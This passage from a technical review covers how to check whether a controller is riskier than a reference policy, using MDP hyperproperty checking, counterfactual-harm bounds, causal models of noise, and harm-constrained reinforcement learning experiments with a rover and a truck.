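The expected total adds the probability of each controller crash and subtracts the probability of each reference crash, so under a scheduler σ it equals F_con(σ) − F_ref(σ). If the maximum over all schedulers is zero or less, no environment in the model makes the controller more likely to crash than the reference. If it is above zero, the maximising scheduler is a counterexample that the engineer can study.

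For controller C, the difference is −1 point if the lorry brakes gently and −2 points if it brakes hard. The maximum is −1, so C passes. For D, the differences are +3 and −5. The maximum is +3, so D fails, and the counterexample is a lorry that brakes gently.

In a side-by-side model, the two crashes belong to different start states. The method then optimises each part separately and adds the results, which gives max F_con − min F_ref. For C this is 4 − 2 = +2, so C fails, as expected when the controller's worst case is compared with the reference's best case.

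The rewards can also express other requirements. Replacing −1 with −½ tests whether the controller is at most half as likely to crash as the reference. Giving different weights to a dented bumper and an injured pedestrian makes the check account for severity.

#### Fair coins from biased ones

Some comparisons require two probabilities to be nearly equal. Gerlach and colleagues give the example of John von Neumann's trick for getting a fair flip from a biased coin: flip twice, return the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. The result is exactly fair if the bias is constant. They ask what happens if the bias can change from flip to flip, with the probability of heads anywhere between 0.59 and 0.61.

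The method rewards one result, penalises the other, and finds the maximum and minimum expected total. The trick is no longer exactly fair, but the two probabilities stay within 0.05 of each other. The largest gap, calculated directly, is about 0.042 and occurs when the first flip of each pair has a 0.61 chance of heads and the second a 0.59 chance.

#### Repeated events and several comparisons at once

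An extended version of the work, *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026), covers events that recur forever, which matters for systems that never stop. One example is a ring of computers that pass tokens to their neighbours, where tokens that meet merge into one. A standard check is whether only one token is eventually left, but a ring in which a faulty computer keeps the last token also passes it. Gerlach and colleagues instead check that all the computers are equally likely to hold a token infinitely often, which is true of the working ring but not the faulty one.

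The extended version also handles several comparisons at once. A designer could ask whether any policy is no worse than the reference for passengers and also no worse for cyclists. The theory covers this case, but the published tool does not yet.

In practice, comparing the controller's worst case with the reference's requires only their maximum failure probabilities. The logical formula looks more complicated because it requires that, for every environment of the controller, there is some environment in which the reference does at least as badly. Gerlach and colleagues show that similar formulas requiring equal probabilities also reduce to comparing minima and maxima.

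### How long the calculation takes

The running time is polynomial in the size of the model when there are only two crash events to compare. With m different events, the unfolded model may need up to 2^m copies of each state, one for each combination of events that may already have happened. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. But the running time is exponential only in the number of different events, and comparing two controllers takes few of them.

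Restricting the schedulers to simple ones, without memory or randomness, can make the problem harder. A tool can determine in polynomial time whether some general scheduler makes two probabilities equal, but the same question is NP-complete for simple schedulers. A general scheduler can reach any value between the minimum and the maximum by choosing at random between the schedulers that achieve them. Simple schedulers can't be mixed in this way, so a tool may have to search through exponentially many of them.

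Gerlach and colleagues built their method on a model checker called Storm and compared it with two tools for more general properties, HyperProb and HyperPAYNT. They ran all three on a laptop with a limit of one hour per test. These are some of the 2026 results:

| Test | States | Gerlach and colleagues | HyperProb | HyperPAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing attack | 423 | under 1 s | 3,055 s | under 1 s |
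| Timing attack | 13,039 | under 1 s | out of memory | 21 s |
| Timing attack | 1,425,379 | 556 s | out of memory | over 1 hour |
| Two program threads | 60,012 | under 1 s | out of memory | 1,076 s |
| Robot and janitor | 994,803 | 7 s | not supported | over 1 hour |
| Robot and janitor | 7,979,603 | 53 s | not supported | over 1 hour |

The timing attack test checks whether someone who times an encryption routine can learn its secret key. The robot and janitor test checks whether a janitor who may block a robot's fixed route across a grid can affect the robot's chance of arriving. The other tools consider only schedulers without memory or randomness. This restriction doesn't change the answer in the robot and janitor test, but it can in the others, so those rows compare tools that solve somewhat different problems.

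In the largest timing attack test, building the model took almost all of the 556 seconds and checking it took less than one second. On one of the larger coin-flipping models, the 2025 tool took 218 seconds and the 2026 tool took 1,761, although both used the same algorithm. Gerlach and colleagues attribute the slowdown to changes in Storm.

The size of the joint model is probably the main limit on comparing controllers. If each car has n possible states, the joint model may need up to n² pairs of states. A joint model of 8 million states, about the largest in these tests, would allow only about 2,800 states per car if every pair could occur. Usually many pairs can't occur, so each car can have more states than that.

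### More expressive logics

Gerlach and colleagues' properties compare only the probabilities of events, but two logics published in 2020 can also relate the runs. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extends the logic HyperPCTL to MDPs, and Dimitrova and colleagues introduce PHL (Probabilistic Hyper Logic). Both let the user write "for every scheduler" and "for some scheduler". HyperPCTL adds quantifiers over the states in which runs begin, and PHL adds quantifiers over the runs.

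PHL can express some useful comparisons between policies. In one of Dimitrova and colleagues' examples, a robot can use either a precise sensor or a less precise one that consumes less power. The formula requires that replacing some uses of the precise sensor with the other never lowers the chance of reaching the goal by more than ε. In another example, two robots share a warehouse, and the formula requires that the first robot's chance of success hardly depends on the second robot's plan. Both formulas have to keep some choices the same at each step of two runs, which a comparison of event probabilities can't do by itself.

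However, checking formulas of either logic against an MDP is undecidable in general. Gerlach and colleagues avoid this problem because a tool can calculate each probability in their properties separately once a scheduler is fixed.

Ábrahám and colleagues make the problem decidable by considering only schedulers without memory or randomness. The restricted problem is NP-complete for formulas with a single "for some scheduler" quantifier and coNP-complete for those with a single "for every scheduler" quantifier.

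The restriction also leaves out some controllers. Consider a driver at a junction who can pull out or keep waiting. Without memory, she has the same chance of pulling out in every second. If that chance is zero, she never pulls out. Otherwise, she is certain to pull out eventually. She needs both memory and randomness for the probability that she ever pulls out to be between zero and one. For example, she could toss a coin on arrival and, depending on the result, pull out at once or wait forever.

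For part of their logic, Dimitrova and colleagues keep general schedulers and approximate the answer with two procedures. One tries to prove a formula using combined schedulers, which may cause false alarms. The other looks for a counterexample among schedulers with limited memory. If neither succeeds, the question stays open.

### Estimating the difference by simulation

Engineers often have a simulator but no model small enough to solve. In that case, they can run each policy many times in the simulator and subtract one observed failure rate from the other. Gerlach and colleagues mention UPPAAL-SMC, a tool that can compare two probabilities statistically in this way.

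The runs can be independent, or the engineer can run both policies with the same noise. Sharing the noise doesn't change the average difference, because each policy still meets every condition as often as before. But it can make the estimate more precise. For two loss scores X and Y,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

In the ten road conditions, controller A collides with probability 0.2 and the policy of holding course with probability 0.5. The variances of the two collision outcomes are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the variance of their difference is 0.41 if the runs are independent. With shared noise, both collide in conditions 1 and 2, so the covariance is 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the variance of the difference falls to 0.41 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.21.

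Estimating the difference in failure probability to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,900 independent runs of each policy, or about 2,000 pairs of runs with shared noise.

For controller B, sharing the noise leaves the variance at 0.41. Condition 5 is the only one in which both B and the policy of holding course collide, so the covariance is 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0. Sharing the noise can even increase the variance. If the reference is a swerve that collides in conditions 5 and 6, controller A never collides in the same condition as the reference, and sharing the noise raises the variance from 0.32 to 0.40.

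With shared noise, the variance equals the share of conditions in which exactly one policy collides, minus the square of the difference between the two collision rates. Sharing noise matters most when failures are rare. Suppose a reference collides on 10 trips in a million and a controller on 8 of the same 10. The variance is about 18 in a million with independent runs and about 2 in a million with shared noise, so a ninth as many runs give the same precision. If the controller's 8 collisions happen on other trips, shared noise doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. The benefit therefore depends on the probability that both policies fail in the same circumstances, which their separate failure probabilities don't determine.

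Two simulations with the same random seed may still receive different noise. If one policy causes an extra random draw, perhaps because its car meets an additional pedestrian, all later draws in that run shift by one, and the two runs no longer have the same weather. Giving each exogenous input its own stream of random numbers prevents this.

Simulation also requires a fully specified environment. If the model doesn't specify how the lorry driver chooses, each batch of runs tests only one way of choosing, and no number of batches proves that the worst way has been tested.

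### Improving a policy from its own records

Sometimes the only evidence is a log of what the old policy did. Research on safe policy improvement looks for a new policy that, with high probability, is not much worse than the old one. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states the requirement with two parameters, an acceptable loss ζ and an error probability δ:

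P(new policy's performance ≥ old policy's performance − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

A common method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), changes the old policy only where the log has enough data. The user sets a threshold, and if an action occurs fewer times than this in a given state, the new policy takes it there with the same probability as the old one. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a formal guarantee requires substantial data for every state-action pair.

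Other methods estimate the improvement directly and keep the old policy unless the estimate is convincing. The method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) adopts a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its improvement is above zero. In more than 2,000 trials on synthetic data, it returned a policy worse than the old one at most 5% of the time. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. The model generates a single answer, as before, unless there is convincing evidence that a larger N helps. The paper's "no-harm guarantee" is asymptotic, so it holds only as the amount of data grows without limit. *Deep SPI* (2025) extends safe improvement to agents that learn a model of their surroundings, by limiting how much each update can change the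 policy's action probabilities.

This caution can prevent useful changes. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) reports simulations of a recommender system in which a safe method never broke its performance constraint but hardly ever chose new actions, even when the old policy was far worse than choosing at random. All these guarantees also concern average performance, so with enough data the methods would accept controller B as readily as A.

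## Can the probability of causing harm be computed?

Controllers A and B each collide in two of the ten road conditions, but only B ever collides where the reference, holding course, would have passed safely. This difference is clear if we know which policy collides in which condition, but we can't work it out from how often each policy collides. More test drives don't help, because no car can drive the same road at the same moment under two policies. The collision rates only limit the probability of causing harm to a range, and narrowing that range requires a causal model or measurements that predict the collisions.

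### The range that two failure rates allow

Let p be the controller's failure probability and q the reference's. Suppose both policies meet the same exogenous inputs, and let b be the probability that both fail. The probability h that the controller fails where the reference would have succeeded is then

h = p − b

The failure rates restrict b in two ways. Both policies can't fail more often than either one does, so b is at most the smaller of p and q. The probability that at least one fails is p + q − b, which can't exceed 1, so b is at least p + q − 1. It also can't be negative. Putting these limits into the formula for h gives

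max(0, p − q) ≤ h ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the range is 0 to 0.2. A is at the bottom, B is in the middle, and a controller that collided in conditions 6 and 7 would be at the top:

| Controller collides in | Both collide | Only the controller | Only the reference | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (A) | 20% | 0% | 30% | 50% |
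| 5, 6 (B) | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 6, 7 | 0% | 20% | 50% | 30% |

Each row is a coupling, a joint distribution that leaves both policies' failure rates unchanged. Every value of h in the range has a coupling that produces it. h is smallest if a number u is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the controller fails when u is below p, and the reference fails when u is below q. If p is at most q, the controller then fails only when the reference also fails. h is largest if the reference instead fails when u is above 1 − q.

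Passing the comparison of averages therefore shows only that some harm-free coupling exists, and the real world may follow a different one. Failing the comparison is more informative, because if p is greater than q, the controller does harm with probability at least p − q under every coupling. The upper limit is also useful, because a controller that fails on one trip in a million can't do harm more often than that.

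The range shrinks to a single value only if one of the policies always or never fails. For example, if the reference policy is not to make the trip, q is 0 and h equals p.

### One transition table, many causal models

An MDP has the same gap, because its transition table gives the crash probability after each action but not how often both actions would lead to a crash in the same situation. An analyst needs a structural causal model to determine that. The three rows above correspond to three such models, which all produce the same transition table.

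In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) describe every causal model that fits a given MDP. They treat each value of a model's noise term as a lookup table that lists one next state for every combination of state and action. A causal model is then a probability distribution over these tables. It fits the MDP if, for every state and action, the total probability of the tables that list a given next state equals the MDP's probability of that transition.

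A robot on a 4 × 4 grid with four possible moves has 16 states and 64 combinations of state and action. There are 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷, possible lookup tables that give a next state for each combination. The probabilities assigned to these tables have to reproduce only 1,024 transition probabilities, so they can be chosen in very many ways.

### The Gumbel-max model

Most researchers deal with this freedom by picking one causal model. The usual choice is the Gumbel-max model of Oberst and Sontag, which Kazemi and Paoletti also use. At each step, it draws a separate random number G for every possible next state s and moves to the state with the highest value of

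log P(s | current state, action) + G(s)

Each G is −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. G then follows a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each state wins with exactly its probability in the MDP. Since G doesn't depend on the action, an analyst can keep the same G and change the action.

After a real run, nobody knows what the noise was, but the analyst can find out which values fit:

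1. Draw the noise for one step of the run.
2. Discard the draw if it wouldn't have led to the next state that actually followed.
3. Repeat until there are enough draws for every step.
4. Replay the run with these draws under the other policy.

Many noise values fit the same run, so the outcome is a distribution over what might have happened.

The model's main attraction is counterfactual stability, which means that an outcome stays the same unless the change of action multiplies the probability of some other outcome by a larger factor than its own. Suppose the controller crashed, and the probability of a crash was 0.2. Switching to the reference multiplies the probability of a crash by 2.5, from 0.2 to 0.5, and the probability of a safe pass by 0.625, from 0.8 to 0.5. Because the factor for a safe pass is smaller, the reference would have crashed too.

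The controller's harm is then zero, which is correct for A and wrong for B. With only two outcomes, counterfactual stability always gives the least harm that the failure rates allow, which is awkward for a safety check.

The answer also depends on how the modeller labels the states, even if the cars themselves don't change. A car that crashes while swerving ends up in a different place from one that crashes while holding course, so a more detailed model might treat the two crashes as different states, and the two safe passes likewise. The two actions then have no next state in common and use separate noise, so their outcomes are independent. The computed harm becomes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is correct for B and wrong for A.

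### A logic for what-if questions

Kazemi and Paoletti built a logic on the Gumbel-max model so that a tool can check requirements about what would have happened. They call it PCFTL, for Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic. A typical formula is

I@t . P≥0.9(φ)

Here φ is a requirement on a run, such as reaching a goal by a deadline without entering an unsafe area. The symbol I stands for a change to the system, usually a switch to another policy, and t is how many steps back the change takes effect.

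With t = 0, the formula is an interventional query about whether the robot would meet the requirement with probability at least 0.9 if it switched policy now. The transition table is enough to answer this. With t = 5, the formula is a counterfactual query about whether, given the run just observed, the probability would have been at least 0.9 if the other policy had taken over five steps ago. Answering this requires the noise inferred from those five steps.

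If the requirement extends past the end of the recording, the tool uses inferred noise for the recorded steps and fresh noise afterwards. This can change the verdict, because two policies may both avoid every obstacle during the recording while one leaves the robot somewhere more dangerous. Users can also combine formulas, for example to build a "regret monitor" that checks whether an alternative policy would have reached a required safety probability when the actual policy fell short.

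In one experiment, a robot on a 4 × 4 grid had ten steps to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe region. With probability 0.1, it made a random move instead of the one its policy chose. Kazemi and Paoletti recorded runs of a deliberately poor policy and calculated how an optimal policy would have done in the same circumstances. The optimal policy succeeded more often, but its advantage was smaller if it took over one step late.

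Other experiments used four tasks, such as finding a key and unlocking a door, from MiniGrid, a collection of gridworlds for training agents. One neural network had trained for 10 million steps and another for 200 steps. The well-trained network met the 0.9 requirement in every task. According to the tool, the other network would have missed it in every task, whether it took over at the start or after ten steps. Each verdict took at most 125 simulated runs.

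These results show that the tool works and is fast, but they are weak evidence that its counterfactuals are right. The 4 × 4 experiment averaged over many recorded runs. That average equals the new policy's ordinary success probability under any causal model that fits the MDP, so the experiment would not have detected a wrong one. The MiniGrid policies performed so differently that an ordinary comparison of success rates would have distinguished them.

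### Bounds over every compatible model

Lally and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities over all the causal models that fit. Searching through the lookup tables directly is infeasible for all but the smallest MDPs, but they prove that the search always reduces to short formulas.

Suppose the observed step had probability r, and another action would have led to a certain state with probability w. If the two actions have no next states in common, the probability that the other action would have led there on this occasion lies between

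max(0, (w − (1 − r)) / r) and min(1, w / r)

This is the range for h divided by the probability of what was observed. If the collision had probability r = 0.2 and the reference passes safely with probability w = 0.5, the range is 0 to 1, so the transition table can't be used to tell whether the reference would have avoided the collision. If r and w are both 0.9, the range is 0.89 to 1. What-if questions are therefore easiest to answer after likely events, but people mostly ask them after rare failures.

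When the actions do share next states, Lally and colleagues tighten the bounds with two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability. They add the other because the Gumbel-max model behaves oddly in a small example. In that example, a system in state 0 can move to states 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moves to state 1. Had it started in state 1, it would have moved to state 0 with probability 0.4 or to state 2 with probability 0.6.

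With no assumptions, both counterfactual probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 for state 0 and 0.65 for state 2. The probability of state 2 has risen from its original 0.6, even though the system could have gone there and didn't. Lally and colleagues consider this unreasonable, and their second assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, rules it out. Under this assumption, observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and not observing a possible outcome can't make it more likely. With both assumptions, the probabilities are exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

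This precision is useful only if the assumptions are true. If the model has a single "crash" state and a single "safe" state, counterfactual stability rules out controller B, because B crashes on a surface where the less reliable reference would have passed. But B is physically plausible, since a swerve can skid. An engineer looking for this kind of harm should therefore drop the assumption, and Lally and colleagues give formulas for doing so.

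The method was tested on five simulated environments. The table gives the average width of the bounds, and the average reward that two kinds of policy would earn if the true causal model were the worst one possible. The robust policies maximise this worst-case reward, while the others maximise reward under the Gumbel-max model.

| Environment | Width with both assumptions | Width with neither | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy |
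|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, reliable moves | 0.08 | 0.10 | 346 | 304 |
| Gridworld, unreliable moves | 0.55 | 0.65 | −81 | −230 |
| Frozen Lake (navigation) | 0.31 | 0.36 | 37 | 3 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Aircraft control | 0.18 | 0.19 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policies were bound to do better on the quantity they maximise, so the size of the gap is more interesting. It shows how much an engineer could lose by trusting one convenient causal model. The bounds were also 4 to 251 times faster to compute than the Gumbel-max probabilities, because they need no random sampling.

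#### More data doesn't close the gap

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly, but they are usually estimates from recorded runs. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) replaces each probability with a confidence interval and calculates bounds that hold for every MDP within the intervals and every causal model that fits any of those MDPs.

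In the gridworld with reliable moves, they asked what an optimal policy would have earned on runs recorded under a worse one:

| Recorded runs used to estimate the MDP | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

The first million runs remove nearly all the statistical uncertainty. The remaining gap of 138 comes from not knowing the causal model, so more runs would not reduce it.

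Lally and colleagues also calculate the smallest number of actions that would have had to change to guarantee a better result. In one gridworld run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have kept most of the what-if runs out of the fire, but none would have reached the goal. Changing two would have brought more than 60% of them to the goal. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes a guarantee requires, so an investigator who relied on it could blame a failure on a single decision when correcting that decision might not have prevented the failure.

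### When a shared random number means something

A simulator can run two policies from the same moment with the same random numbers, but the probability of harm it computes still depends on how it shares those numbers between the two runs. The difference in failure rates is the same however the numbers are shared.

Sharing random numbers between the two policies has a causal meaning when each number represents something real that the controller can't influence. In the rover simulator, one number is the friction of the ground. If the simulator draws 0.4, the rover drives on a surface with that friction under both policies, and the equations of motion determine the rest. An engineer can test those equations by driving a real rover on surfaces of known friction.

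The result is an artefact when the random number merely picks an entry from a table. A common method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment for each possible next state and checks where a random number u falls. Kazemi and Paoletti warn that counterfactuals from this method are highly sensitive to the order of the states. Suppose the controller crashes with probability 0.2 and otherwise passes the obstacle on the left, while the reference crashes with probability 0.5 and otherwise passes on the right:

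| Order of the outcomes | Controller crashes when u is | Reference crashes when u is | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| crash, left, right | below 0.2 | below 0.5 | 0% |
| left, crash, right | above 0.8 | below 0.5 | 20% |

Both simulators reproduce the failure rates perfectly, but their estimates of harm are at opposite ends of the possible range, only because they list three outcomes in different orders. Gumbel noise removes the dependence on order, but the noise value assigned to each state isn't a physical quantity either.

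Most driving simulators probably mix the two kinds of randomness. The weather may be a physical input, while a pedestrian's decision to cross is drawn from a table. An estimate of harm is only as reliable as the least physical draw that affects it. An engineer can improve the estimate by replacing that draw with something closer to a cause, such as the moment when the pedestrian sees the car.

### Narrowing the range with measurements

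Outside a simulator, an analyst can narrow the range by measuring the circumstances. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) studies this for experiments such as website tests, where each user sees either the old version or the new one. If half the users in each group stay, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half the users and driven away the other half. If each user's outcomes under the two versions were independent coin flips, the change would harm a quarter of users without changing the average.

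Kallus divides people into groups by what is known about them beforehand, applies the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds within each group, and averages the results. For controllers, with p(x) and q(x) as the failure probabilities in circumstances x, this gives

average of max(0, p(x) − q(x)) ≤ h ≤ average of min(p(x), 1 − q(x))

He proves that these bounds are sharp, meaning that the data are compatible with every value between them. The bounds coincide only if, in practically every group where the two policies act differently, at least one policy's outcome is certain.

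Suppose a sensor can distinguish road conditions 1 to 5 from conditions 6 to 10. The reference always collides in the first five, so no controller can cause harm there. It never collides in the last five, so every collision there is harm. B collides in one of the last five conditions and A in none, so this single yes-or-no measurement is enough to establish that the probability of harm is exactly 10% for B and 0% for A.

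A sensor that distinguishes odd-numbered conditions from even ones would leave the range for B at 0 to 20%, because B's failure rate is 20% in both groups and the reference's is 60% in one and 40% in the other. Measurements narrow the range to the extent that they predict which policy will fail.

In practice, researchers must estimate p(x) and q(x), often by machine learning, and a poor estimate can make the range wrong. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, found a safer way to use such predictions in a randomised trial. Their algorithm estimates each patient's chances of success and failure with and without the treatment, then sorts patients into four groups by which of these chances is highest. They prove that these four groups give the sharp bounds if the estimates are right. The algorithm calculates the bounds from the actual successes and failures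 in each group, so bad predictions widen the range but don't bias it.

In one set of simulated trials with 500 patients, the true share of patients harmed was 0.1%. When Liang and Wu put the predictions of a simple learning method directly into the formula, the average range was 2.5% to 11.7%, and it never contained the true value. When they used the same predictions only for sorting, the average range was 0.1% to 15.2%, and it contained the true value in 77% of trials. The range can still miss when the true value lies at its edge, as here, because each trial is a limited sample.

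They also applied the method to a real trial of HIV drugs, counting a treatment as successful if the patient's CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, had increased after about 20 weeks. A combination of two drugs had a success rate about 12 percentage points higher than one drug alone. Based on the failure rates alone, the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 43.6%. Using the patients' medical data narrowed this range to between 0.4% and 31.8%, but allowing for sampling error brought the lower limit back to zero. So although the combination worked better on average, it could have been worse for nearly a third of patients.

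### Assuming how the outcomes go together

An analyst who wants a single number has to assume something about the coupling. Some statisticians assume that the two outcomes are independent within each group, which gives h = p(1 − q). Others assume only that the outcomes aren't negatively correlated, which makes p(1 − q) the upper limit on h. For the ten road conditions, this weaker assumption halves the range to between 0 and 0.1. It is plausible for driving, because a slippery road is hard for every driver, but it is false for controller A if the reference is the swerve, since the two never collide in the same condition. Liang and Wu reject independence because no trial can test it.

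Li and colleagues need a single number because they train policies with a penalty for harm. In their example with four patients, everyone's outcome under both surgery and medication was given, so harm was a matter of counting. Real patients reveal only one of the two outcomes. Li and colleagues therefore assume a copula, a formula that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. With normally distributed outcomes, the share of patients in state x who do worse under action a than under the reference action a′ is

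Φ( (r(x, a′) − r(x, a)) / σ ), with σ² = σₐ² + σₐ′² − 2ρσₐσₐ′

Here r is the average outcome, σₐ and σₐ′ are the standard deviations under the two actions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The data determine all of these. They don't determine ρ, the correlation between a patient's two outcomes, and its effect can be large. If action a is better by one point on average and both standard deviations are one point, the formula gives:

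| Correlation ρ | Share harmed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 31% |
| 0 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 1% |

As ρ approaches 1, the share falls to zero. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values of ρ to see whether the conclusions change.

The method was tested on 8,916 synthetic patients modelled on people with HIV, each followed for 60 months and given one of four drug combinations. With ρ = 0 and a penalty of 5, the learned policy had an estimated harm rate of 8% and an average outcome of 5.1. A policy trained without the penalty had an estimated harm rate of 27% and an average outcome of 6.1, so the penalty reduced estimated harm by about 70% and the average outcome by about 16%. The treatments in the records did worse than both policies, with an estimated harm rate of 38% and an average outcome of 3.3.

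The results look similar for ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, where the learned policy has a harm rate of 11%. However, Li and colleagues report exactly the same harm rates for the other policies at all three values of ρ, even though their formula makes harm depend on ρ. Their table therefore isn't convincing evidence that the choice of ρ hardly matters.

### Should anyone act on a number that no trial can check?

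The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue for counterfactuals with an example that Sarvet and Stensrud re-examine. In a randomised trial, a drug for a deadly disease lowers mortality among men by 28 percentage points, which is compatible with the drug harming nobody. Mueller and Pearl combine the trial results with records of men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, and calculate that exactly 21% of all men would die with it but live without it. They conclude that an analyst who only compares averages would miss this.

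Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the records show whether each man would choose the drug. The drug lowers mortality by 70 points among men who would choose it and raises mortality by 70 points among men who wouldn't. The figures imply that 30% of men are in the second group, and 30% of 70 points is 21 points. Comparing averages within each group thus reveals the same harm and also identifies the men who should not take the drug.

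They prove that, with a trial and records of this kind, a counterfactual analysis can establish the presence of some harm exactly when a comparison of averages finds harm in one of the two groups. For a trial alone, the same equivalence follows from the lower bound max(0, p − q), which is positive only when p > q.

The theorem is about what such data can prove, so it doesn't settle the choice between A and B. If no sensor can detect condition 6 in advance, comparing averages won't reveal B's 10% harm, but a simulator with the right causal model can. An engineer who trusts the simulator then has a reason to prefer A.

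The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn doubt that exact figures such as the 21% are very useful. Sarvet and Stensrud cite their result that a trial alone gives an exact probability of harm only if death is certain or impossible in one arm, which they call "a most unusual state of affairs". Mueller and Pearl's example depends on an equally odd situation, in which every man who would refuse the drug dies if he takes it and every man who would choose it dies without it.

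Dawid has also compared groups such as "patients whom the drug would kill" to an imaginary can-opener. If nothing measurable before treatment distinguishes these patients, a doctor can't identify them and treat them differently. Sawant and Stensrud add that with more than two outcomes, telling whether a treatment benefits more people than it harms often requires strong assumptions that can't be tested even in principle. Their tuberculosis example shows that even a correct count can lead a hospital to switch from one treatment to another until it returns to the first.

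Kallus accepts that the share of people harmed is unknowable but considers it clearly relevant to a decision, so he reports the range. Sometimes the range is enough to decide. Replacing the reference with a controller lowers the failure rate by q − p and causes harm with probability at most min(p, 1 − q). With p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the failure rate falls by 0.3 and the probability of harm is at most 0.2, so anyone whose harm aversion λ is below 1.5 should accept the controller whatever the coupling. If Waymo's cars crash 68% less often than human drivers, as Teoh and colleagues estimated, and every crash counts equally, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 2.1. For anyone with a higher λ, the decision depends on how many of the remaining crashes a human driver would have avoided, which can't be computed from crash rates.

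## What have experiments comparing controllers with a reference found?

In a simulator, an experimenter can run a controller and another driver under the same noise and count how many of the controller's crashes the other driver would have avoided. This number can't be worked out from crash rates alone. Vaskov and colleagues made this comparison with their rover and with a truck that has to park its trailer. To their knowledge, they were the first to use counterfactual harm as a constraint in reinforcement learning.

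### Three constraints, from weakest to strictest

Each state in these simulations has a violation score. For the rover, the score is above zero when the rover has run into the wall or the obstacle, and it grows with the depth of the overlap. Let V be the largest score in a run, with later violations counting slightly less. The three constraints on the controller are:

1. **On average:** E[V of the controller] ≤ E[max(0, V of the default)], averaged over all starting states and all noise.
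2. **At each visited state:** from every state the controller reaches, its expected V is no higher than the default's, or than zero if the default's is negative.
3. **Under the same noise:** from every state the controller reaches, E[max{0, V of the controller − max(0, V of the default)}] = 0.

The inner maximum in the third constraint means the controller doesn't have to keep a wider margin than necessary. If braking would leave the rover two metres from the wall, passing one metre from it does no harm.

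The first constraint compares averages, so the controller can offset new violations by preventing others. It may overshoot from every start where the default stops safely, as long as it stops safely from as many starts where the default overshoots. Comparing only the worst few per cent of runs doesn't help, because the controller can offset violations in the same way among those runs.

The second constraint prevents a controller from making up for worse results in one state with better results in another, but it still allows this between different noise outcomes in the same state. The controller can skid where the default would have stopped, provided that it does better when the noise is more favorable. Only the third constraint rules this out.

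### Twenty thousand starts

The truck's default, like the rover's, is to brake as hard as possible, but the truck keeps its wheels at their current angle. In the truck task, the violation score also rises with the square of the speed, so a fast collision counts more than a slow one.

To measure harm during training, the program ran the default from each state the controller had visited, with the same noise the simulator had used. It ran the default for five steps (2.5 seconds) in the rover task and four in the truck task, and used a learned estimate for later steps. This lengthened training by 5% for the rover and 25% for the truck.

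Vaskov and colleagues trained controllers under two versions of each constraint, one limiting the size of the violation or harm and the other limiting its probability. For comparison, they trained four controllers under absolute rules, always starting them from rest. They tested every controller from 20,000 random starts, including some from which the default fails. "Success" in the table is the share of runs that reach the goal safely, counting only runs from starts where the default stays safe.

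| Constraint in training | Rover: harm | Rover: success | Truck: harm | Truck: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, size | 6% | 96% | 23% | 79% |
| Average, probability | 4% | 97% | 19% | 92% |
| Each state, size | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| Each state, probability | 3% | 89% | 18% | 92% |
| Same noise, size | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
| Same noise, probability | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |
| Absolute rules (four methods) | 5–10% | 92–96% | 16–20% | 89–91% |

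A same-noise constraint gave the lowest probability of harm in both tasks, but the best version of it differed between them. In the truck task, limiting the size of the harm worked better than limiting its probability, even at reducing the probability. Vaskov and colleagues explain that when a collision is inevitable, the truck can avoid adding harm only by braking at exactly the maximum rate, which a controller that draws its actions from a bell curve rarely does. In the rover task, the size version did slightly worse than the probability version of the plain average constraint. An engineer with a new task would therefore have to try both versions.

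In the truck experiment, the default stayed safe from 78% of the training starts. The controller failed from 20% of these under the average constraint and from 6% under the same-noise constraint. If the test starts had the same mix, failures that the default would have avoided account for about 16 of the 23 points of harm under the average constraint and 5 of the 11 under the same-noise constraint. The remaining 6 or 7 points must come from starts where the default also fails and the controller made things worse. So compared with the average constraint, the same-noise constraint removed most of the new failures but hardly reduced the number of cases where the controller made an existing failure worse.

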